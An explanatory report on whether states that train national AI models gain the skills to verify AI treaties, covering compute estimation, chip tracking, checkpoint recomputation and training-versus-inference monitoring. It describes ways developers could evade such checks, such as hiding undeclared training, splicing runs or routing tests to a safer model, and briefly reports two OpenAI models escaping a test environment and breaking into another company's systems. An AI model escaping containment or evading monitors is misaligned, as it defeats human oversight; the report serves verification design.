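# Does training national AI models give states the expertise to design and carry out AI verification?

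## What AI verification involves and why model builders might be good at it

AI verification means checking claims that companies or states make about how they develop and use artificial intelligence, usually to confirm that they are keeping an agreement. No treaty yet limits the training of AI models, but governments and AI companies have begun to discuss such limits. If nobody can check a limit, each side has to guess whether the other has broken it.

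Several states fund or direct efforts to train AI models at home. These programmes mostly have economic or cultural aims, such as building a domestic industry or a model that handles the national language well. They may also produce engineers who know from experience how large-scale training works, and a future agreement would need such people. It is not yet clear whether that experience makes someone good at designing checks on another state's AI work, or at carrying them out.

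### Training runs, clusters and compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training run sets these parameters. Computers pass data through the model in batches, measure how far its predictions are from the data, adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs.

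One machine cannot do this work for a large model in any reasonable time, so developers use a cluster: thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, joined by a fast network so that they can work on the same model. Compute is the amount of computing work done or available. Engineers count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips and time. For the standard type of language model they estimate the compute of a training run as

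C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the short pieces of text from which the model learns. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction on each token and four more to work out the adjustment.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) documents one of Meta's training runs in unusual detail. Training the model, which had 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, each with a maximum speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Utilisation, the share of that maximum that a run achieves, was roughly 40%. At that rate, the training would take a little over two months of continuous work. But the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in one 54-day period, and Meta's engineers attributed more than three quarters of these stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

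Experience might help an inspector interpret these figures. Suppose a developer with the same cluster declares the same model but reports utilisation of only 20%, so that the run took more than four months. The engineers may have tuned the cluster badly, or they may have run it at 40% and spent half the time training something they did not declare. Both explanations fit the arithmetic, so the inspector has to judge whether 20% is believable for that cluster and that team.

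An agreement might cap the operations in a single run or the number of chips a state holds, or restrict certain chips to inference. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists other things outsiders might check, including where AI systems are located, what data was used in training and whether a developer followed its declared safety procedures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives narrower examples, such as checking that the model running on a given set of chips is the one that passed certain tests. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds verification tools, so it benefits if people believe they will work.

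Most proposals start from compute. The Board gives largely physical reasons for this: advanced models need a great deal of compute, large clusters are hard to hide, and chips, unlike data and algorithms, cannot be copied. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Techniques for examining a model's inner workings, by contrast, are too weak for one party to use them to prove much to another. So a good part of AI verification would involve chips, power supplies and network cables, and only partly machine learning.

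### Designing checks and carrying them out

Designing verification means choosing which claims to check, deciding what evidence would settle each one, specifying the instruments and the access inspectors get, and trying to work out how someone might cheat. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes some of the problems a designer has to anticipate. A developer can evade a scheme that tracks chips by location or shipment by renting computing capacity in another country. Rival states would have to audit each other's monitoring hardware for hidden backdoors. Experts also disagree about whether verification can be built into the chips themselves. Optimistic estimates put it at two years and tens of millions of dollars, while other experts consider it impossible.

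Part of the design work is political. Engineers don't learn from training models which rules two rival governments will accept. Amodo asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check several rules and others only one.

Carrying out verification means applying the agreed procedures on site. Inspectors compare the declared chips with those in the building, read logs, question the operators, decide whether an odd reading indicates a fault or an evasion, and write a finding that governments will act on. They have limited time to examine a system that somebody else built, and the owner may be entitled to keep parts of it covered. Designers can look up what they don't know or ask a colleague later, but inspectors may never get a second look at something they missed.

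A state could help design a verification scheme without supplying inspectors, or supply inspectors for a scheme that others designed. A national model programme might therefore help a state with one of these jobs but do little for the other.

### Three levels of model building

A government can announce a national model after doing any of three rather different things.

The cheapest approach is fine-tuning, in which a team takes a model released by a foreign developer and trains it further, for example on text in the national language. The team learns to prepare data, run training software and measure results. But because it starts with a working model and needs only a modest number of chips, it may never encounter the failures that dominate a large training run.

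Training a model from scratch starts from random parameters. The team has to assemble trillions of tokens, choose the model's architecture, split the work across thousands of chips, and decide what to do if the error suddenly jumps partway through. Engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at one point in training, and go back to them when a run goes wrong. A team that has done this knows what genuine training records look like, including the jumps in error and the restarts from earlier checkpoints.

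A state that trains its own model may still know little about the hardware. Many developers rent their computing, and the cloud company handles broken chips, cooling and the network. Only a state that also builds and runs the cluster, or works closely with a domestic firm that does, has people who know how the power draw of a hall of chips changes when training starts, or where to attach a monitor to the network without slowing everything down.

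If compute is the most promising thing for outsiders to verify, the people who run computing clusters have the experience closest to an inspector's work. A programme that trains an excellent model on rented foreign machines may produce few such people, so the quality of its model is a poor guide to the inspection skills its staff gain.

### The argument that building teaches inspection

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known version of this argument about nuclear weapons. Their paper *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) draws on interviews with designers at the American weapons laboratories. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. The designers had physics textbooks, computer simulations and archives of earlier designs, but they also relied on judgement formed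 over years of working beside older designers and comparing their predictions with the results of real tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if states stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons, and the last experienced designers retired, the skill could fade and a later generation would have to reinvent part of it.

Their historical evidence includes the Soviet bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium design in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949. The delay is weaker evidence than it looks, since the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build reactors in those years, but the testimony about apprenticeship does not depend on it.

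In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), the business scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal made a related argument about firms. They argued that a firm's own research produces inventions and also builds its capacity to recognise, absorb and apply useful knowledge produced elsewhere. That capacity depends on what the firm already knows about related subjects. Hiring a few outside experts is only a partial substitute, because much of the useful knowledge concerns the firm's own routines. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to notice new developments in it.

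For states, this suggests that a country with its own model builders can see what a foreign laboratory's technical report leaves out. It could also pick up verification research from abroad and tell sound proposals from sales pitches. But these benefits depend on the builders' experience being related to verification, and adapting a chatbot to a national language is only loosely related to inspecting a cluster.

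The tacit-knowledge argument assumes that engineers do the work themselves, which has recently become less true. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026) reports that, according to research Anthropic published in June 2026, Claude models were already writing the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase. An engineer who mostly supervises AI agents may pick up less of the feel for a training run that comes from fixing one by hand. However, supervising agents also gives the engineer practice in judging work done by others, which is similar to inspection.

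### The argument for informed outsiders

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, also sociologists, doubt that people must do a kind of work to judge it. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) and *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss and judge that work without doing it. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with those who do the work. Collins and Evans find it in good managers of scientific projects, some specialist journalists, and reviewers who assess proposals a little outside their own field.

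Collins used himself as a test case. He had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, without doing their physics himself. In 2006 he and one of these physicists each wrote answers to the same technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which was the physicist. Seven could not decide and two chose Collins.

The result is a real problem for the view that only builders can understand building, but it is much less clear that it applies to inspection. Collins had to convince friendly readers in writing, whereas an AI inspector has to find out, in a room full of equipment, whether a competent and possibly hostile operator is hiding something. MacKenzie and Spinardi studied how people make weapons, and Cohen and Levinthal wrote about firms that wanted to profit from what they learned, so applying any of this work to AI inspection requires extrapolation.

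Tacit knowledge and interactional expertise lead to different expectations about inspectors. If tacit knowledge matters most, former engineers should catch evasions that equally intelligent colleagues without hands-on experience miss. Inspectors from states that only fine-tune models should do worse than those from states that run clusters. Skill should also decline some years after a national programme closes, even if it keeps good records. If interactional expertise is enough, years spent among model builders should predict an inspector's performance about as well as years spent building models. A state without a programme could then train good inspectors by placing them in AI companies or in a government institute that tests AI models.

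A trial inspection could in principle show which of these predictions is right. The organisers would plant a violation in a real cluster and send in teams with different backgrounds to look for it.

Collins and Evans argue that interactional expertise takes long immersion among practitioners, and that reading or a short course is not enough. If a state has no model builders at home, its future inspectors have no practitioners to talk to unless foreign companies let them in. A national programme could therefore matter by giving a government people to learn from, even if builders make no better inspectors than anyone else. Some tasks also require a builder's skills, such as a check in which the inspecting team has to repeat part of a declared training run.

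### Why the question arose in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reproduced it with 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and Willison (2026) later reported 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. The signatories warn that companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing such development, should that become necessary, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

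The letter came out shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The experts Nolan cites say that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that can be used to verify that a slowdown is happening.

National programmes could supply neutral inspectors. Most people who have worked on the largest training runs are employed by the companies that an agreement would have to inspect. thezvi reproduced a tally of about 26,000 LinkedIn profiles across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division. Far from all of these people train models, but few governments have a comparable pool of staff. A government that wants inspectors who have built models and have no ties to those companies must either hire people away from them or train its own.

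Diplomacy has also advanced, though it has not reached inspection. The United States and China agreed after a summit in Beijing in May to open a government dialogue on AI. The first session took place during the September trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a notification system at those talks for AI incidents that could affect national security. Days later the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to meet again on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said Washington also hoped to exchange norms for testing large models, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). After the summit,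 he announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

An incident channel needs someone to answer calls but doesn't need inspectors. Binding limits look distant, given the two presidents' positions reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, had already judged in July that mutually binding agreements with real force were probably out of reach for now.

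Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, nevertheless thinks the talks are useful. American officials cannot simply trust their Chinese counterparts when they say they test for a given danger, but they can often tell from a serious conversation whether the other side has thought hard about the danger and worked on safeguards. Collins and Evans say an informed outsider can make this kind of judgement through discussion. Delegates also need enough expertise to ask a follow-up question when the first answer is fluent.

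On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain wants to pursue the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. The proposal includes independent checks, which would be a step towards verification, alongside human oversight and the disclosure of risks. The checks would need qualified people to carry them out, and most G20 members do not have a leading AI company to recruit them from.

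### What can count as evidence

No inspector has yet entered a data centre under an AI treaty, so all the evidence on whether model builders make good verifiers is indirect. Engineers can analyse a proposed check to work out what its designers and users would have to know. This tells a government which skills it needs, but not where people best acquire them. Working prototypes offer some evidence on that, because one can look up whether the people who built them had ever trained a large model. They are less informative about how well a check would work against a state determined to evade it, because a prototype usually runs on equipment whose owner wants it to succeed.

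Evidence on inspections with something at stake has to come from older treaties. Inspectors have visited chemical and nuclear sites for decades, and only some of them came from states or firms that operated the technology. Researchers can use the records of these inspections to check whether such experience helped under political pressure. The analogy to AI is loose in at least one respect, because a cluster's operator can change what it is computing within minutes, whereas a chemical plant is slow to rebuild.

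The staff lists, technical reports and spending of a national model programme are evidence of what a state learned. They can show which of the three levels of building it reached and whether the engineers remained available to the government afterwards. They cannot show how those engineers would perform as inspectors. Testing that would require giving them a claim to check. South Korea came close to such a test when a dispute broke out over whether its national models were trained from scratch. This is a single case, and a government examining its own companies has powers that a foreign inspector would not have.

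State-run testing institutes routinely examine advanced models, so they can show whether a government can recruit and keep technical staff without training a large model of its own. But they usually study how a model behaves, and a treaty might require inspectors to examine the cluster behind it. Surveys and treaty records on inspectors address a separate question, whether a finding will be believed. An inspected state may reject a correct report because of the inspector's nationality, regardless of the inspector's engineering experience.

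## What designers and inspectors need to know for each verification task

If two governments agreed to limit the number of operations a developer may use to train a model, each would want to check several claims about the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reduces these to four: that developers did the computing work they declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that nobody is running an undeclared cluster. A cheat has to defeat only one of these checks and will presumably choose the one that the inspectors do worst. A state that is excellent at auditing training records but has nobody who can trace chips would therefore be a poor verifier.

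Claims about undeclared work are especially hard to settle. A developer can show that it trained a model by producing the records of one run, but to show that it trained nothing else, it has to account for everything its chips did. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, lists this imbalance among the main difficulties of checking AI agreements. Even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the report finds that states could probably verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

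*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Safe AI Forum, divides methods for checking such claims into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. On a plain reading of the terms, oversight means people visiting sites, reading records and questioning staff; proof means calculations that another party can repeat or confirm; and infrastructure means monitoring equipment in or around the chips. Engineers who have trained models should have most to offer on proof and something to offer on oversight. They should have less to offer on infrastructure, because tamper-resistant hardware is mostly the work of other specialists.

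### Counting and locating chips

The simplest check is physical inspection. Under the scheme Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, each state would declare how many AI chips it has and where, inspectors would visit the data centres to count them, and cameras would be left in place to show that none leaves. This could start immediately if inspectors had access to the buildings. MIRI's *Summary* of their work compares the visits to those under the START nuclear treaties. MIRI, the research institute where both worked, argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone, so it has a strong interest in showing that a halt is feasible.

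Inspectors can count the chips at a declared site correctly and still miss chips running elsewhere. Baker and colleagues therefore propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, using identifiers that are hard to forge. This would not cover the millions of chips that manufacturers sold before any such system existed. States could trace the owners of many of these, though probably not all.

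Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a question, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. A cheater can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, and using several servers in different countries can narrow the area further. The main weakness is that anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart expect that chips would need better protection against tampering before a rival state could rely on their answers.

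Chip makers and their distributors know which chips were made and who bought them, and data-centre technicians can recognise a given chip in its rack or notice that someone has opened its casing. Protecting the key requires security engineers. People who trained a model on rented machines would be no better at counting chips than any other careful person.

People who have trained large models could help designers decide which chips are worth counting. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheat could spread one large training run over several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. Whether that is practical depends on how much a run slows down when its parts communicate over slow links, which people who have trained models across several sites could judge.

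### Estimating the compute of a training run

The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the size of a declared run. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, it comes to

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The time this takes depends on the number of chips, their maximum speed and the utilisation:

time = operations ÷ (chips × maximum speed × utilisation)

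On 4,096 chips that can each perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run takes about 59 days at 30% utilisation and 44.5 days at 40%.

Now suppose the developer declares 59 days at 30% utilisation, when the cluster could really reach 40%. The declared model needed only three quarters of that time. In the rest, the cluster could do another 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a third as many as the declared run used and enough to train a model of 35 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The developer could mix the hidden work in with the declared work throughout, which would avoid a suspicious two-week gap. An inspector who cannot tell what utilisation the cluster could really reach would find the declaration consistent.

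Near a legal limit, an error of this size changes whether a developer appears to have complied. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer that declared 8 × 10²⁴ operations but secretly used a third more to train the same model would have used 1.07 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

Baker and colleagues name three signs of hidden work: the declared job seems needlessly slow, the chips draw more power than the job should require, or the chips' detailed physical behaviour does not match the job. To recognise these signs, inspectors need some idea of how fast the job should run on that cluster and how much power it should draw. Utilisation varies from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, the hardware and the quality of the programming, and Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable figure as an unsolved research problem.

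An inspector can also get the formula's inputs wrong. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation should count only those. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so an inspector who assumes the wrong format will get the maximum speed wrong by about a factor of two. Engineers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which keeps the chip busy with work that the rule's six operations don't include. A dishonest developer can also pad its code with useless operations to explain why the chips were occupied, which Baker and colleagues rate as the hardest trick of its kind to counter.

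Performance engineers, who work to raise utilisation, and operators, who see which machines fail, have the best sense of what is plausible. Little of their work is visible from outside. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a company's utilisation can stay flat from year to year even though its engineers are working hard, because each generation of faster chips and larger clusters makes the old level harder to reach. Their knowledge therefore goes out of date, and someone who last tuned a cluster two chip generations ago has a poor sense of what is plausible on a current one.

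This is the strongest case so far for a national programme, because a team that has trained a 70-billion-parameter model on similar chips can compare a foreign declaration with its own logs. But the comparison can also mislead. A team that never got above 30% chip utilisation may be too ready to believe a rival who declares 30%.

### Estimates from outside the company

For years, outsiders have estimated the training compute of leading models from prices, chip purchases and performance. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train and that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point and added that some had taken far fewer, according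 to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

One of the estimators, Vladimir Nesov, has explained publicly where the error may lie. Commenting under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit format. After the announcement, Nesov halved the implied cluster time, from what 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips would supply to what 25,000 would. Nesov now assumes 16-bit numbers, fewer tokens per parameter, utilisation of perhaps 40% rather than 60 to 70%, and about 450 billion active parameters rather than 650 billion. Nesov is a careful estimator who understands how such models work, but lacked a few facts that any engineer on the project could have supplied.

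Outsiders can estimate a company's spending more easily than the size of a training run. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates the company's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. But that total also includes customers' requests, failed experiments and all other uses, so it sets only a loose upper limit on any single training run.

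The episode is better evidence about remote estimation than about inspection, since an inspector on site would ask for the number format and look at the logs. But it does suggest that domestic engineering talent cannot make up for lack of access. A state could employ excellent model builders and still misjudge a foreign run several-fold from published information. Outsiders also cannot check the corrected figure any better than they could make the original estimate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU's rules and a 2023 US order, since revoked, similarly relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

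The disclosure also affects what designers choose to measure. backslashN, the user who started the thread, took it as bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large amounts of compute, since cheats would need less compute than most people had assumed. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the really dangerous capabilities require, and thought the strongest Claude models might well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish said that a legal threshold at 10²⁶ would miss some capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. A lower threshold covers more runs, including smaller ones, so inspectors have more declarations to check and more clusters worth visiting.

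In November Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its developers refine it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good results. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss figures, along with reservations about using them as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning. To check a declared loss, an inspector would need the model as it stood before that stage and test text that was not in its training data. Training teams know how easily test text slips into the training data and makes the loss look too good. They also know how easily a developer trying to stay under a limit could make a model look worse than it is.

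The obvious alternative to such uncertain outside estimates is a company's own records of what its chips did. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log all its computing work in chip-hours, with the type of chip, the user, the model and the purpose of each job. They argue that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that stricter auditing could hold the error to about 6%, compared with a third for outside estimates. Even so, 6% of 100,000 chips like those in the example, at 40% utilisation, could do about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, several times the lower threshold that Anthropic recommends. The auditors would also need to know what the company's researchers normally do, so that they could judge whether a job labelled "monitoring" really was monitoring.

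### Telling training from inference

An agreement might let a state keep a large cluster if the cluster is only used to run finished models. Most chips that can run models can also train them, so inspectors who confirm the number and location of the chips still have to determine what the chips are doing.

One method is to monitor the chips from outside. The verifier records power draw, network traffic and how busy the chips are during known training and known inference, then uses these records to train a classifier that sorts new cases. Ansari reports that such classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody was trying to fool the classifiers in those tests, and researchers have not systematically tested them against deliberate disguise.

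Even 95% accuracy could produce mostly false alarms. Imagine a data centre that runs 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are forbidden training. If the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, it will flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about fifty innocent ones. Inspectors would then have to investigate about sixty alarms at a site whose owner resents every visit. Power readings alone are even weaker evidence. Training BLOOM, an openly released language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady 150 kilowatts, but a climate simulation can draw power just as steadily. Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for this kind of monitoring.

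Scher and Thiergart prefer to make forbidden training physically impractical. They would divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside world. Groups that train a model together must repeatedly combine the adjustments each has computed. For a model of 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, one full set of adjustments is 140 gigabytes, and a training run normally exchanges it many thousands of times. An answer of 1,000 tokens to a customer is only about four kilobytes of text, so a connection fast enough to serve customers would be far too slow for ordinary training.

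Network engineers can install the slow connection and confirm that nobody has added a second cable. Whether the chosen speed is slow enough depends on how far a clever team could compress the adjustments or exchange them less often, and researchers keep getting better at both. Reinforcement learning also causes problems, because the model generates much of its own training material, and that step looks like inference.

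A state with experienced training teams could have them try to get around proposed limits by giving them a cluster with those limits and seeing what they manage to train. A programme that followed a published recipe on a standard cluster would have taught its teams little about getting around such limits. A university group that works on training over slow connections might do better, even if it has never trained a national model.

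Inspectors need a different kind of experience, closer to that of data-centre operators, who see thousands of jobs and know what normal power use looks like. MIRI suggests that inspectors could gain some of this knowledge by temporarily examining sample jobs at the site to learn which patterns are harmless there. Their state would then not need a comparable cluster of its own, provided that the owner did not arrange the samples to mislead them.

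### Re-running part of a declared run

Recomputation is the check that most resembles a model builder's ordinary work. Baker and colleagues describe a version that goes roughly like this:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and keeps the code and data used between them.
2. After the run, the verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. On a cluster that both sides trust, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint of a pair and repeats the training up to the later one.
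4. If the result comes close enough to the saved checkpoint, that stretch of the record passes.

The developer could also hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint on the day it saves it, which would stop anyone from rewriting the record.

If a fraction f of the stretches is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of checking at least one false stretch is about 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With 22 checks, this is 90% if 10% of the record is false, but only 20% if 1% is. Suppose the record of the 70-billion-parameter run has 1,000 stretches. Repeating 22 of them would take about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, or a month on 128 chips at 40% utilisation, which verifiers could manage. For a 90% chance of catching a record that is 1% false, they would need about 230 checks and ten times the computing.

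A clever fake can involve fewer false stretches than that. A developer might join the records of two separate runs and present them as one, so that only the stretch containing the join is false. A verifier who checks 22 of 1,000 stretches has about one chance in 45 of checking that one. Baker and colleagues propose running tests that need little computation on every stretch, such as looking for an abrupt jump in the parameters. They also describe training code that secretly copies in parameters calculated beforehand, so that repeating the calculation always gives the "right" answer.

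Several defences limit the developer's freedom. The verifier can require random starting parameters and a random data order, and can check whether each checkpoint shows the strongest memorisation of the text it was most recently trained on, as a genuine checkpoint should. So far, researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. A random data order is also impossible when a model generates its own data during training, as in much reinforcement learning.

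An inspector has to recognise innocent irregularities as well as fraud. Any real training record will contain interruptions like those in Meta's Llama 3 run, and perhaps a change of data halfway through. Someone who has read only the protocol will take a sudden jump in the parameters as a sign that two runs were joined together, while someone who has trained large models will think of three or four innocent causes and know which log file to ask for. Nobody has tested whether this experience makes inspectors better at catching fraud or just more likely to find innocent explanations for it.

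Getting another team's code to run is also difficult. Training depends on the exact hardware and on small random differences in how chips add numbers, so an honest repeat will not match perfectly, and the verifier has to decide how much difference to allow. The problem is worse with unfamiliar chips. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software takes something like 10,000 times as much computing as using the real one. Inspectors trained on Nvidia hardware might therefore struggle with a record from Chinese chips, however many models they had built.

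Fine-tuning teaches part of this, since a team that fine-tunes a model also saves checkpoints and compares results.

### Confirming that the tested model is the deployed model

Some agreements might require models to be tested before release, for instance to see whether they would help someone build a biological weapon. A developer could pass by submitting a weaker or more cautious model than the one it later sells.

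Scher and Thiergart propose running the tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the model's parameters and signs it together with the test results. Later, the chips that serve customers calculate the fingerprint of the model they are running, and inspectors compare the two. If the chips lack this protection, inspectors can take a random sample of customers' questions and run them again on the tested model to see whether it gives the recorded answers. Baker and colleagues think engineers could make inference repeatable enough for this at low cost. They also note that the developer's code might secretly pass safety-related questions to a safer model, so inspectors have to examine the code around the model as well as the parameters.

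Commercial practice complicates the comparison. Developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run, add filters and send easy questions to a smaller version. Changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so an inspector can't use it to decide whether a compressed copy still counts as the model that passed the test. A sensible inspector would probably repeat some of the tests on the copy, and would need to know which abilities compression tends to damage.

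Engineers who run AI services or adapt other people's models deal with these things every week. For this task, a state that only fine-tunes and serves foreign models may know nearly as much as one that trains its own. Security engineers would have to judge whether to trust the signature. The tests are also a problem. MIRI notes that AI capabilities in 2026 are still outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them.

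A person inside the company might notice a switch without using cryptography. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic chose this arrangement voluntarily, and few companies would offer the same access to inspectors from a rival state.

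### Protecting the site's secrets

The example model's parameters fill 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, and they may be the most valuable thing the developer owns. No government will let foreign inspectors near them without strong protection, so an agreement needs managed access, meaning rules that let inspectors answer their question without learning the site's secrets.

In Baker and colleagues' version of the trusted cluster used for recomputation, the verifier supplies and operates the computers in an inner room, so it knows that nobody has rigged them. The inspected state controls everything around that room. It blocks radio signals, watches the operators, searches people on their way out and limits how much information leaves, perhaps to a single "pass" or "fail". These controls allow the developer's data to be brought in freely.

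Protected areas on the chips could do the same job with less building work, but their security record is discouraging. Baker and colleagues cite a report by the chip maker Intel that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and replacing four million Nvidia H100s would cost about $120 billion.

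Each government would want to examine the design of the monitoring devices and take apart a random sample to rule out hidden backdoors. The monitors that would reveal the most have to sit so close to the AI chips that engineers would need to redesign the surrounding hardware, much of which is proprietary. Few people outside the chip companies know enough to do that, and a national model programme that buys its chips abroad will not teach its engineers how.

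Amodo, the verification hardware firm, lists proof of secure erasure as another useful tool. In a typical version, the verifier fills a machine's entire memory with random numbers and asks for them back. If the machine returns them all correctly and fast enough, it had no room for hidden code or a copied model. Cryptographers and hardware engineers can design such a test without knowing how to train AI models.

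Model builders can contribute one thing, which is knowledge of which facts are secret. The number of chips in a data hall may be harmless to reveal, while the mixture of training data, or the way a team adjusts its settings during a run, may be what gives the developer its lead. Without this advice, negotiators could agree to reveal valuable secrets, or protect so much that inspectors cannot do their work. A state needs this advice at least as much when it opens its own sites as when it inspects another state's.

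### How much of this a national programme teaches

The value of builders depends partly on when an agreement is reached. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties, such as chips that count their own operations, are also the least mature. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often substitute for missing technology. If governments reached an agreement before the devices were ready, they would have to send in more inspectors, give them wider access, and rely more on their judgement.

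Early inspections would also involve a lot of talking to staff. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as relatively simple methods with plenty of precedent, though they are unsure how well these would work against a small group of loyal employees. An interviewer who has trained models can ask why a team went back to an earlier checkpoint, and will notice if the answer makes no sense. Someone with long experience of talking to such engineers might notice too, if Collins and Evans are right about informed outsiders. Neither is likely to find a hidden data centre by interviewing the people who run the declared one.

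The table shows what a team learns by training a model from scratch on rented chips, and what more it learns by also running the cluster. The ratings are inferences from how each method works.

| Task | Who knows most about it | Help from training on rented chips | Further help from running the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Chip makers, data-centre technicians, security engineers | Little, except in deciding which chips to count | Much for counting, little for remote location |
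| Estimating a run's compute | Performance engineers in training teams, cluster operators | Much, if recent and on similar chips | Much, especially in judging faults and power use |
| Telling training from inference | Cluster operators, network engineers | Some, mainly in anticipating disguises | Much |
| Re-running part of a declared run | Training teams | Much | Some |
| Matching the tested model to the deployed one | Security engineers, teams that serve models | Some, though fine-tuning may teach nearly as much | Little |
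| Protecting the site's secrets | Security engineers, chip designers | Little, except in knowing what is secret | Some, in planning access to the building |

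## Prototype verification systems and who has built them

Engineers have begun to test recomputation on real hardware, mostly for inference, because repeating one answer from a finished model takes far less compute than repeating part of a training run. Even repeating an answer is difficult, because a model may respond differently to the same question.

### Why repeated runs differ

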